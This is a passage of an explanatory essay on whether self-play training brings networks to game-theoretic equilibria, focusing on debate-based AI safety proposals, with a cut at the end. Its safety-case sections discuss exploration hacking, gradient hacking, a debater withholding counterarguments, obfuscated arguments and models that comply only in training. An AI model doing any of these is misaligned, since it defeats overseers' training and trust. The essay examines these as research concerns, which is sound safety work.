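# Do Neural Networks Trained Against Each Other Reach the Equilibrium of Optimal Players?

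## Games, equilibria and players trained by gradient descent

Several proposals for making AI systems safe use a *training game*, in which two or more systems play against each other and the game's payoffs serve as their training rewards. The designers choose rules under which optimal players would also behave well, for instance by answering questions truthfully. This reasoning comes from game theory, which studies situations where each player's outcome depends on the other players' choices as well as its own (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, 2015). But the players are neural networks trained by gradient descent, a procedure that improves a single objective through many small corrections. The proposals work only if gradient descent brings the networks close to the behaviour that game theory predicts for optimal players.

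### Payoffs, policies and equilibria

In a game, each player has a set of available moves and receives a *payoff*, a number that depends on everyone's moves. A player's *policy* is the rule for how it acts in every situation. Game theorists more often call this a strategy. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018), a paper on poker-playing networks, uses both words to mean a probability for each available move in each situation that the player can tell apart from others. A network's policy is determined by its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. A policy that chooses some moves at random is a *mixed strategy*. Because payoffs then vary by chance, players compare expected payoffs, the averages over many rounds. A two-player game is *zero-sum* when one player's gain is always the other's loss.

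Matching pennies is one of the smallest games in which randomness matters. Two players, usually called Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal it. Even wins 1 from Odd if the coins match and loses 1 to Odd if they differ. The table gives Even's payoff first.

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

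Suppose Even shows heads with probability p and Odd shows heads with probability q. Even's expected payoff is then (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and Odd's is the negative of that.

A *best response* is a policy that earns the most possible against a fixed policy of the other player. Suppose Even shows heads 60% of the time. Odd's best response is to show tails every time, which wins 60% of the rounds and loses 40%, so Even averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If Even moves to 50% heads, the first factor in the formula becomes zero and Even averages 0 against any opponent. Even cannot guarantee itself more than that, because Odd can also play 50% and hold Even to 0. The *value* of a game is the average payoff that one player can guarantee itself and the other can prevent it from exceeding. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has one.

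*Exploitability* measures how far a policy's payoff against a best response falls below the value of the game. When Even shows heads 60% of the time, its exploitability is 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2. For a general probability p of heads, it is |2p − 1|, so a player who always shows heads has an exploitability of 1, the maximum in this game. Brown and colleagues calculate exploitability for each player and add the two figures, while Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, take the average. If both players show heads 60% of the time, the first convention gives 0.4 and the second 0.2, so comparisons across papers need to account for the convention used. Rudolph and colleagues explain that the measure is useful because a player with zero exploitability at least ties on average with any opponent, provided that it plays each role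 half the time, and because in complex games even a low positive exploitability tends to go with reliable winning.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 50%. With any other pair of policies, at least one player can gain by changing its policy. For example, if Even favours heads, Odd does better by playing tails, but once Odd favours tails, Even does better by playing tails too. John Nash showed around 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

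In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy also guarantees a player the value of the game, even against an opponent who always responds perfectly. *Easy as ABCs* (2024), a paper on learning algorithms for games, points this out. Other games lack this guarantee. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but following an equilibrium policy does not protect a driver who keeps left among people who keep right.

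Training rarely reaches an exact equilibrium, so a looser notion is needed. In an *approximate equilibrium*, no player can gain more than a small payoff ε by changing only its own policy. If Even shows heads 60% of the time and Odd 50%, Even has nothing to gain, but Odd could gain 0.2 by always showing tails, so the pair is an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.2. If both show heads 60% of the time, Even gets 0.04 and could get 0.2 by always showing heads, a gain of 0.16. Odd gets −0.04 and could get 0.2 by always showing tails, a gain of 0.24, so ε is 0.24. The two gains add up to 0.4, which is the sum of the two exploitabilities. These sums are equal in every two-player zero-sum game because the players' current payoffs cancel, so a pair of policies with low exploitability is always an approximate equilibrium.

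### How a network learns to play

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to lower a number, such as an error, or to raise one, such as a reward. A computer works out how that number would respond to a tiny change in each weight, shifts every weight a short step in the direction that improves the number, and repeats. When the number is a reward, the steps go uphill, but the method is usually still called gradient descent. The calculation covers only the immediate surroundings of the current weights, so it can't reveal a much better policy that lies far away, beyond a stretch of worse ones.

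A network learning a game is trained on its payoff, which often comes only at the end, rather than on a list of correct moves. Training from rewards is called *reinforcement learning*, and *policy-gradient* methods do it by adjusting the policy directly. The network plays many rounds, drawing its moves at random from its current probabilities. Training then raises the probability of moves from rounds that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of moves from rounds that turned out worse. Each update follows the average of R · ∇ log π(a), where π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the move a, R is the reward that followed, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction in the weights that increases log π(a) fastest. Averaged over enough rounds, this is a gradient step on the expected reward. Rudolph and colleagues describe how the methods in common use, such as proximal policy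 optimisation (PPO), also include terms that keep the policy partly random and mechanisms that limit how far one update can move it. The network learns only from moves it makes, so training does not reinforce a winning move that it never tries.

In *self-play*, a network trains against a copy of itself or against a second network that is learning at the same time. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way of training AI systems and counted self-play among its attractions. A randomly initialised player need only beat another random player at first, and its task gets harder as its opponent improves. Self-play had already worked well in Go, chess, shogi and the video game Dota 2.

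### A target that moves

When a network learns to classify photographs, the photographs and their labels don't change during training. Once the error has fallen and leveled off, the engineer can conclude that small changes to the weights have stopped helping. The network may have missed a better solution, but the error still measures how good the present one is, by the same standard as at the start of training.

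A game gives no such fixed standard, since each player's payoff depends on a policy that training is also changing. Suppose each player in matching pennies adjusts its probability of heads, p for Even and q for Odd, by gradient steps. Even's payoff changes with p at the rate 2(2q − 1). If Odd shows heads 60% of the time, that rate is positive and Even drifts towards heads. Odd's payoff changes with q at the rate −2(2p − 1), so as soon as Even favours heads, Odd drifts towards tails. Once q drops below one half, Even's rate turns negative and favouring heads loses on average. If Even keeps playing heads 60% of the time while Odd moves from 60% heads to 40%, Even's average payoff falls from 0.04 a round to −0.04.

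Rudolph and colleagues note that policy-gradient learners in plain self-play generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically instead of settling at an equilibrium, and that self-play can produce policies that are as exploitable as the game allows. But in their experiments, algorithms that other researchers had designed specially for such games did not outperform well-tuned policy-gradient methods.

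This makes reward curves hard to interpret. If one network plays both sides of a zero-sum game, its average reward is zero throughout training, whether it has mastered the game or learned nothing. Separate curves for two networks are more informative, but they can also mislead. If Odd reaches 50% heads and then stops learning, Even's payoff is zero at every value of p. Even's gradient is therefore also zero, and its curve stays flat at the value of the game, which is what an optimal player would earn. But Even may be showing heads every time, and a new opponent who notices this will win one point per round.

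Success against the opponents a player met in training is weak evidence of how it will do against others. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies in Two-Player Atari Games*, Ding, Su and colleagues (2022) distinguish beating a fixed set of opponents from finding equilibrium policies. On small test games and two-player Atari games, they found that adversarial opponents could exploit policies produced by several established methods, including some designed with equilibria in mind. The comparison calls for some caution because they were presenting rival algorithms of their own, but the distinction between the two aims does not depend on those results.

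In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline the argument that a developer would have to make before trusting a system trained by debate. They accept diminishing returns from training, along with outputs that look roughly reasonable, as evidence of a *local equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by making a small change to its own weights, though a large change might help. Their argument also claims that the local equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium in the full sense, which requires separate evidence.

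### Debate, and the question it raises

Irving and colleagues devised debate for questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two AI systems receive the same question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making a limited number of short statements to defend their own answer or attack the other's. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each system for winning. The judge has no payoff. Both debaters can run on the same weights, which keeps them evenly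 matched. Because human time is expensive, another network can learn to predict the human's verdicts and decide most of the debates. After training, the debate is optional because users want the opening answer.

The definitions from matching pennies also apply to debate, where a policy covers every debate on every question because the same weights determine what the debater does in all of them. Buhl and colleagues define equilibrium over weights or policies, as a state in which neither debater can improve its expected payoff with a different policy. So a debater can handle a few questions badly and still be near equilibrium, as long as this reduces its average payoff only slightly.

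Irving and colleagues base their case on the claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, they hope that at every Nash equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, that some version of gradient descent, such as self-play, can find an approximate equilibrium, and that debaters at equilibrium are about as strong as AI systems trained without any safety measures. The first hope concerns *optimal players*, which find the best policy available to them, either with unlimited computation or within a stated limit. Theorists can prove a good deal about such players. But the second hope concerns actual networks, and Irving and colleagues wrote that optimal play is unachievable for any practical system and that they knew of no theory that explains why self-play should stably converge to it.

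The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also researches debate, works with the same mixture of ideal and actual players. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a page of AISI's research agenda, says that predictions of how powerful AI systems will behave currently rest on extrapolation from less capable models and on calculations of optimal strategies for agents with unlimited or limited computation. These calculations describe players that have already found their best policy, so AISI wants to pair any proof about a training method that assumes enough resources with evidence that training converges in practice. Designers who reason about optimal players but deploy trained ones need grounds for expecting the two to behave in the same way.

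## The equilibrium assumption and the premises it rests on

Buhl and colleagues give the most detailed account of what those grounds would have to be. They sketch a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent, trained by debate, that does research inside an AI company in a data centre with no outside connection. Much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, since the sketch is meant to show what evidence a developer would need. For each claim, they list the evidence and any *defeaters*, which are possible facts that would undermine that evidence.

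Their first key claim is that training has reached an "approximate global equilibrium". "Global" only distinguishes this from a local equilibrium, so they mean an approximate equilibrium in the ordinary sense.

1. Some pair of policies is an approximate equilibrium of the training game, and networks with realistic amounts of computation could carry it out.
2. Training has brought the networks to a local equilibrium.
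3. That local equilibrium is also an approximate equilibrium.
4. Therefore, the trained networks are at an approximate equilibrium.

Lines 2 and 3 imply the conclusion without line 1. But theorists can investigate line 1 before anyone trains a network, and if no realistic network could play the equilibrium, no amount of training would reach it.

### An equilibrium of whole policies

J₁(θ₁, θ₂) is the first network's expected payoff when the two networks have weights θ₁ and θ₂. At a local equilibrium, J₁(θ′, θ₂) ≤ J₁(θ₁, θ₂) for every θ′ close to θ₁, and the same kind of inequality holds for the second network. At an approximate equilibrium, J₁(θ′, θ₂) ≤ J₁(θ₁, θ₂) + ε for every θ′, near or far. Concluding that a local equilibrium is also an approximate one therefore means claiming that neither network could gain more than ε even by switching to policies that training never came near.

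These inequalities compare whole policies, not moves in a single debate. Suppose a debater loses an argument about a drug trial because it attacked the sample size, when an attack on the dosage would have won. The networks may still be at equilibrium if every change to the weights that produces the better attack hurts the debater's results in other debates at least as much as it helps in this one, for example by making it attack the dosage in trials where the dosage was fine.

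Equilibrium also depends on whether the alternatives are weights or policies. A network of a given size can carry out only some of the policies the game allows, so two networks may be at equilibrium among networks of their own size even though a larger network could beat either of them.

### Whether a realistic equilibrium exists

Real networks have limited computation, so Buhl and colleagues ask for a proof about players with limited computation. Their sketch uses a variant called prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. They want an equilibrium in which the estimator needs at most a polynomial factor more computation than the prover. If the prover takes C steps on a problem of size n, the estimator may take C times some fixed power of n, but not C times 2ⁿ.

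A proof is the right kind of evidence for an existence claim, and Buhl and colleagues name no defeaters for this one. But the requirement only limits the estimator's computation relative to the prover's, and leaves open how much the prover needs. Buhl and colleagues list as an open problem whether polynomial-time algorithms could play the two roles at all. Even a polynomial factor can be far too large in practice, since n³ is a billion when n is 1,000. A proof that suitable policies exist also gives no method for finding weights that implement them.

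### Whether training has converged

Diminishing returns and reasonable-looking outputs are modest evidence for a local equilibrium. A critic who replied to the forum version of the sketch by Buhl and colleagues expected the debaters' Elo, a rating calculated from wins and losses, to keep rising indefinitely with further training. If so, a developer can't rely on improvement stopping and needs some other way to tell how much skill is enough.

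A debater can be far from an equilibrium even when training it further brings diminishing returns. Suppose, for example, that each doubling of the amount of training adds 20 Elo points. Each version then beats the one before it in only 53% of debates, and each gain takes twice as much training as the last, so the curve of Elo against training looks nearly flat. But after ten more doublings, the debater will beat today's version in 76% of debates. If a win scores 1, a loss scores 0 and evenly matched debaters average 0.5, today's version has an exploitability of at least 0.26, and it may not have reached even a local equilibrium.

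### From local to global

To defend the step from a local equilibrium to a global one, Buhl and colleagues first need to show that training could find a global equilibrium in a realistic time. Their evidence, which they call weak, is that algorithms can quickly solve some games in which one player commits first, provided that a table can list every situation, which is impossible for debate. They also give a reason this might fail. A network may have learned from many examples to recognise that something is true without having a chain of reasoning for it, much as an experienced engineer can sense that a design will fail. In a debate, the network must turn this knowledge into deductive steps. The resulting tree of claims might be so large that training takes far too long to reach equilibrium, even though the network had the knowledge from the start.

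Next, they need to show that training is likely to end at the global equilibrium. They claim that the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids well-rewarded behaviour so that training won't reinforce it. They describe this claim as mostly a hunch and leave its evidence box blank. They also name two other ways training could go wrong. One is *gradient hacking*, in which a model uses knowledge of how training will change its weights to manipulate the process. They set this aside because they assume that their system is not extremely superhuman. The other is that gradient descent gets stuck at a local optimum. They have no good evidence against this, though they think learning theory might provide some.

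The blank box is a more serious gap than its small place in the argument suggests. Line 3 would be false if a network got stuck at a local optimum, which can happen even if the network has no aims of its own. So even a complete solution to exploration hacking would leave line 3 unsupported, unless there were also some reason to think ordinary failures of this kind are rare or do little harm.

Finally, they need evidence that exploration hacking has not taken place. They call this an exploration guarantee, which would show that the model is not passing up large rewards from strategies it hasn't tried. They don't know how to get one and describe this as a major gap. Directly measuring how much reward a model was passing up, whatever the cause, would help with exploration hacking and would also reveal a network that had got stuck.

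UK AISI acknowledges the same gap in its alignment team's research agenda. The team's theoretical guarantees concern the equilibria of games, so it needs "some reason to believe that converged training implies game equilibria". This sentence appears in a passage on exploration hacking, but the need is broader. The team adds that learning theory can be used to predict when training will come close to the optimum, but only if everything is convex. A convex loss is shaped like a single bowl, so a point where small steps no longer help must be the bottom, but a neural network's loss doesn't have this shape.

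Pfau (2025), a co-author of the sketch, also said in the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that the convergence proofs for convex problems do not usually apply to the models developers train today. He hoped for help from singular learning theory, which suits neural networks better. It might identify informative ways to perturb a model's weights, and so show whether performance that looks converged really is. He said such results were still a long way off. UK AISI likewise writes, in describing a project on a new training algorithm, that it is hard to predict which solution today's optimisers will converge on.

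Even if networks had convexity, the argument could still fail. In matching pennies, each player's expected payoff is a linear function of its own probability of playing heads, so any local equilibrium is also a global one. But gradient steps can keep the players circling that equilibrium, so line 2 fails in this game even though line 3 is true.

### What the assumption leaves unproved

If a developer could show that training had reached an approximate equilibrium, this would establish how well the networks play the game, but not whether their answers are true. Pfau therefore separates the claim that every equilibrium of the game is honest from the evidence that training has reached one. A convincing case also needs a sound judge and some reason to expect the same behaviour in deployment. Buhl and colleagues put the honesty of equilibria and the quality of the judge under one key claim, that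 the game rewards correct answers, but either can fail without the other.

The equilibrium assumption can fail even when nothing else is wrong, because a debater may not play as well as it could. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a list of research problems, includes the case of a debater that could find the counterargument that exposes a flaw but avoids doing so, which leads to a wrong conclusion. This can happen even if every policy that earns the maximum reward is safe. The rules would have rewarded the counterargument, a sound judge would have accepted it, and the debater may behave in deployment exactly as in training.

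Honesty can fail even when both debaters play optimally and the judge makes no mistakes. Buhl and colleagues worry that a debater could define the same term differently in different parts of an argument. For instance, in an argument that a program is "safe", the word might mean "never crashes" in one branch and "can't be broken into" in another. A judge who sees only the claims at the ends of the branches could correctly accept each one, even though the whole argument is invalid. Prover-estimator debate does not punish this inconsistency, so optimal debaters might exploit it. They might also win with *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find.

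A faulty judge is a different problem, because the rules would reward honesty if the verdicts were right. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training but worry about systematic ones. These can arise because people misjudge the truth or because the network that simulates their verdicts does so inaccurately. If judges trust any claim that comes with precise figures, for example, debaters at equilibrium will supply precise figures whether or not they are correct. Better training makes this problem worse, because debaters that play closer to their best responses exploit the judge's weakness more fully. Buhl and colleagues similarly note that exploration doesn't necessarily lead to better outcomes when the reward function is bad.

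Behaviour can also change after training. Equilibrium is defined by the average payoff over the training questions, so reaching it doesn't show how a debater will handle new kinds of questions. A model might distinguish deployment from training and comply only in training, which UK AISI describes as a worst-case failure outside the training distribution. Buhl and colleagues propose to continue training during deployment. Every answer or action would go through debate, and the developer would retrain the networks at regular intervals. Some errors would still get through between updates, so they also have to show that a few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm. They restrict their case to settings where they think this is plausible.

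### Whether trained agents maximise reward

Game theory describes players who try to get the highest payoff. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, denies that reinforcement learning generally produces such agents. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), he defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He expects most trained agents not to be reward optimizers.

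Turner argues that training with reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, which builds habits in the network. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. If the robot later works out that the button causes the reward, it still has no reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened a tendency to seek reward itself. He adds that a capable robot that cared about clearing rubbish would avoid the button, since pressing it would change what the robot cared about and leave the rubbish where it was.

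Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms converge to a policy with the highest possible reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of estimates of the long-run reward available from every situation, and updates each entry from its neighbours until the numbers settle. Turner replies to this apparent objection that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world. He argues that a real agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself, so real agents will not explore as thoroughly as the theorems require.

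Others argue that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, and so should eventually produce agents that pursue it. An agent that understands its situation well and picks whatever it expects to be rewarded should outscore one that relies on habits. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that try to maximise it. He also points out that training selects equally for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. These points show that we can't conclude from selection alone that agents will pursue reward, but they don't show that agents won't. Turner thinks generally intelligent agents will probably care about reward to some degree, as a secondary aim.

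In 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which do not learn to predict how the world will respond. PPO is one of them, so the argument applies to much of the training that debate would use. The essay *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* restates his thesis in a narrower form that is hard to dispute: a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily take actions to maximise the reward function. For example, a debater rewarded for winning in training may have acquired a habit of checking its opponent's arithmetic without having any aim of winning.

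But the equilibrium assumption does not require debaters to want to win, because a best response is defined only by payoffs. If a debater wins as many debates by checking arithmetic as it could with any other policy, it is playing a best response, whatever its motive. The relevant measure is how much reward the policy earns on the training distribution, the range of situations it meets in training. Buhl and colleagues argue similarly that they need not look for scheming, which is hard to define, if they can show that the model is not forgoing substantial reward.

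This reply answers the objection about motives, but it requires the debater's reward to be close to the highest available, and a high reward may not be close enough. A debater that wins nearly all its debates against a weak opponent has a high reward but may still be missing refutations that would win the rest. Turner's point about exploration therefore still holds. Guarantees of optimal play depend on exploration that real training doesn't carry out, whether or not the debater wants to win.

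The reply also does not cover situations outside training. One debater might aim to win, another to find the truth and a third to please the judge, and all three could earn the same reward in training. They could still behave quite differently on a new kind of question, or when the judge is absent. Continued training would eventually correct the differences that reduce their reward, but only after the debaters had acted on them.

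Motives can also affect whether training reaches equilibrium, even though the definition of a best response doesn't involve them. A debater that understands that training will change it, and cares about something other than reward, has a reason to avoid the behaviour that training would reinforce. Training could then fail to produce a best response.

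## Being close in payoff and being close in behaviour

Two trained networks can be at an approximate equilibrium, with almost nothing to gain by changing their policies, and still behave quite differently from players at an exact equilibrium. Showing that they are at an approximate equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee that they will behave as their designers expected.

### A small gain and a different outcome

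In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, defecting is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is at least as good as cooperating whatever the other player does.

Now suppose they play 100 rounds, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Both cooperate throughout and average 3 a round. Either player's best alternative is to defect in the last round, when no time remains for punishment. This earns 5 instead of 3 in that round, a gain of 0.02 a round when averaged over the game. Defecting one round earlier gains 2 and then loses 2, and defecting before that loses more than it gains. The two strategies are therefore an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.02.

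At every exact Nash equilibrium of this game, however, both players defect in all 100 rounds. If an equilibrium included some cooperation, there would be a last round in which a player cooperated. That player would earn more in that round by defecting. By defecting in every later round too, it would still earn at least the 1 a round it was already getting there. This change would raise its total payoff, so the pair could not have been at equilibrium. The cooperating players differ from the equilibrium in every round, and their payoffs are three times as high. In a game of 1,000 rounds, ε falls to 0.002, but their behaviour is no closer to the equilibrium.

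The economist Roy Radner found a similar effect among firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce, in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980). Radner assumed that firms settle for nearly optimal responses. A cartel can then survive for any given length of time in an approximate equilibrium if the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, but every approximate equilibrium is close to the competitive one when there are many firms and the industry is short-lived. So a small ε can ensure behaviour close to equilibrium in some games, but a developer has to show that the training game is one of them.

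The gain in the prisoner's dilemma looks small partly because it is averaged over 100 rounds. In the last round alone, defecting raises the payoff from 3 to 5. *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players* (Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour, 2026) therefore treats two kinds of approximate equilibrium separately. An *ex ante* equilibrium limits the gain from deviating as valued at the start of the game, while a *contemporaneous* equilibrium limits it as valued when the player deviates. Averaging over questions in debate can similarly hide a large gain on some of them.

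### Finding a point near a true equilibrium

Computer scientists distinguish finding an approximate equilibrium from finding policies close to an exact one. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) measures closeness by the largest difference in the probability of any move. For any one game, a small enough ε guarantees closeness, but that ε may have to be extremely small. The paper shows that in games with three or more players, an approximate equilibrium can lie at a distance of almost 1 from the game's only equilibrium, even when ε is doubly exponentially small, as in 1/2^(2ⁿ). For n = 10, this number has 308 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. The paper compares this to a physical system that is only slightly off balance but far from any position where it would rest.

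A computer can easily check whether policies form an approximate equilibrium by using the table of payoffs to work out how much each player would gain from each alternative move. Nobody knows an equally efficient way to check that policies are near an exact equilibrium when there are at least three players. Etessami and Yannakakis show that finding such policies is at least as hard as the *square-root sum problem*, which asks whether √d₁ + … + √dₙ is at most k, for given whole numbers d₁, …, dₙ and k. The difficulty is that the sum may be so close to k that telling them apart takes a huge number of digits. Since the 1970s, researchers have failed to show that this problem is even in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check efficiently.

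The proof turns the sum into a three-player game with a single equilibrium. In that equilibrium, one move has a probability of either 0 or nearly 1, depending on the answer to the sum. Anyone who could estimate this probability to within 0.4 would know the answer. An approximate equilibrium might not give the answer, because a player may lose very little payoff by making the wrong choice.

Etessami and Yannakakis show that in two-player games, for any desired closeness to an exact equilibrium, there is a sufficient ε whose number of digits grows only polynomially with the size of the game. This result helps little in practice with debate, a two-player game, because the size of the game is the size of its full payoff table. A table covering every possible debating policy would be far too large to write down, so the theorem may require an ε far below anything that training could reach or a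 developer could measure. *The Complexity of Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2026) likewise warns that an approximate equilibrium's payoff guarantee need not control its distance from an exact equilibrium.

### From a payoff gap to an error rate

Users of a debate system need a low *error rate* δ, the fraction of questions that the trained system answers wrongly. They don't need its move probabilities to match those of an optimal player. A payoff gap limits the error rate only if wrong answers lower the payoff substantially.

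Consider a hypothetical debate game with value v, averaged over all questions. A debater answers a fraction δ of them wrongly, and its opponent plays a best response. On questions that the debater answers correctly, the opponent can hold it to the value of the game for that question. Suppose that every wrong answer leaves it at least g below that value. The debater's average payoff is then at most v − δg. Its exploitability ε is the shortfall from v, so

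ε ≥ δg, and therefore δ ≤ ε/g.

Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores 0 and the value is 0.5. If the opponent can refute every wrong answer with certainty, g is 0.5, its maximum in this game. A debater with an exploitability of 0.01 then gets at most 2% of its answers wrong. If the opponent can win only 52% of debates against a wrong answer, g is 0.02, and a debater with the same exploitability can get up to 50% wrong. The bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because a debater that gets half its answers wrong and loses 0.02 on each has an exploitability of exactly 0.01.

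If a developer knows only that the pair is an approximate equilibrium, the bound is weaker. One debater's exploitability could then be as high as 2ε, the sum of both players' largest possible gains, and its error rate as high as 2ε/g.

The payoff g that a player loses by giving a wrong answer depends on the rules, the judge and what an opponent can discover. If a wrong answer is defended by an obfuscated argument that no opponent can feasibly refute, g may be zero, and the bound then places no limit on the error rate. If a fraction h of questions allow wrong answers that lose less than g, the bound becomes δ ≤ h + ε/g. For example, if 5% of questions have such answers and wrong answers to the rest lose at least 0.5, an exploitability of 0.01 allows an error rate of up to 7%. The remaining errors are likely to be concentrated among the wrong answers that lose little, since correcting them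 adds less reward during training.

The calculation also assumes an opponent that can respond perfectly to every question. A network of limited size may be unable to do this, so ε could be too low if measured against one. Even from an accurate bound on δ, a developer could not tell which questions the system gets wrong or how much harm the errors would do.

### When a game has several equilibria

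When a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, the two players can take their policies from different ones, unlike in games generally. Each player still gets exactly its value, and neither can gain by changing, because an equilibrium policy guarantees its player the value of the game against any opponent. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (Yannakakis, 2008) describes this for a class of two-player games on graphs with chance moves, where the equilibria are exactly the pairs of optimal strategies.

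All equilibria of a zero-sum debate have the same payoffs, but they may differ in honesty. If a judge can't check certain claims, a debater that tells the truth about them and one that makes them up may both guarantee the value of the game. A developer who wants honest answers therefore needs every equilibrium to be honest, or some reason to expect that training will reach an honest one.

In other games, the equilibria can differ in payoff as well. In a *stag hunt*, two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. A hunter who chooses hare always gets 3. If both choose stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who chooses stag alone gets 0. Both choosing stag is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing hare. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability q, a hunter who chooses stag gets 4q on average, which is better than hare only when q is above 0.75.

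Suppose the hunters choose stag with probabilities p and q, and both learn by gradient steps. The first hunter's expected payoff is 4pq + 3(1 − p), which changes with p at the rate 4q − 3. The second hunter's rate is 4p − 3. If p and q both start below 0.75, both rates are negative, and the hunters drift to hare even though both would be better off if both chose stag. With small, equal steps on the probabilities themselves, they reach stag only if p + q starts above 1.5, which happens one time in eight if every starting point is equally likely. Both outcomes are exact equilibria, so measuring exploitability or ε would not show that the hunters had reached the worse one.

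The learning rule can also affect which equilibrium the players reach. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studies an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 per round when both cooperate and −2 when both defect. This game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, including one where both players always defect and one where both play *tit-for-tat*, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's previous move.

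An ordinary gradient learner, which Foerster and colleagues call naive, improves its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂) as if the opponent's weights θ₂ were fixed. Their method, LOLA, instead improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next gradient step. This step depends on θ₁, so a LOLA learner can adjust its own policy to influence what the opponent learns. For example, if the LOLA learner cooperates only with an opponent that has cooperated, the opponent's next gradient step will favour cooperation. A naive learner does not account for this benefit because it comes only after the opponent's weights have changed.

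The table gives their results over 50 training runs, in which the learners could calculate their gradients exactly. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they tested a repeated version of matching pennies.

| | Naive learners | LOLA learners |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of tit-for-tat, prisoner's dilemma | 20.8% | 81.0% |
| Average payoff per round, prisoner's dilemma | −1.98 | −1.06 |
| Probability of equilibrium play, matching pennies | 0.0% | 98.8% |

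The naive learners' payoff shows that they almost always defected, so the 20.8% can't be the share of runs that ended in steady cooperation. When the learners had to estimate gradients from sampled play, tit-for-tat was still much more common among LOLA learners (66.4%) than among naive learners (20.0%). Foerster and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on a game in which two players collect coins, and a player loses points when the other takes a coin of that player's colour. Naive learners picked up coins of either colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA learners took were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when each learner had to infer its opponent's policy from behaviour instead of reading its weights.

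Players who can choose how they learn also have a reason to choose LOLA. In the prisoner's dilemma, switching from naive learning to LOLA raised a player's payoff from −1.99 to −1.28 against a naive opponent, and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA opponent.

But LOLA doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. *COLA* (2022) points out that each LOLA learner assumes its opponent is naive, which is false when both use LOLA. LOLA can also push learners away from stable fixed points, where ordinary gradient learners would stay. *LOQA* (2024) describes a later method, stable opponent shaping, which tries to address these problems by mixing LOLA with a steadier method that has strong convergence guarantees. The experiments therefore show that changing the learning rule can change the outcome of the same game, but they don't provide a reliable way to select a desired equilibrium.

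### High prices: equilibrium or failed optimisation?

Economists have faced a similar problem with algorithms that set prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated firms that repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each firm used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from charging each price in each situation. With two firms, 15 possible prices and a memory of one round, the table had 3,375 entries. The algorithms mostly chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes chose at random, which they did less often as training went on. After each round, they updated only the entry for the situation they had been in and the price they had charged.

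Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. They treated a session as finished when neither algorithm's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds. In the main experiment, two firms' profits reached 85% on a scale where 0% is the one-round equilibrium profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the figure ranged from 70% to 90%. It was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

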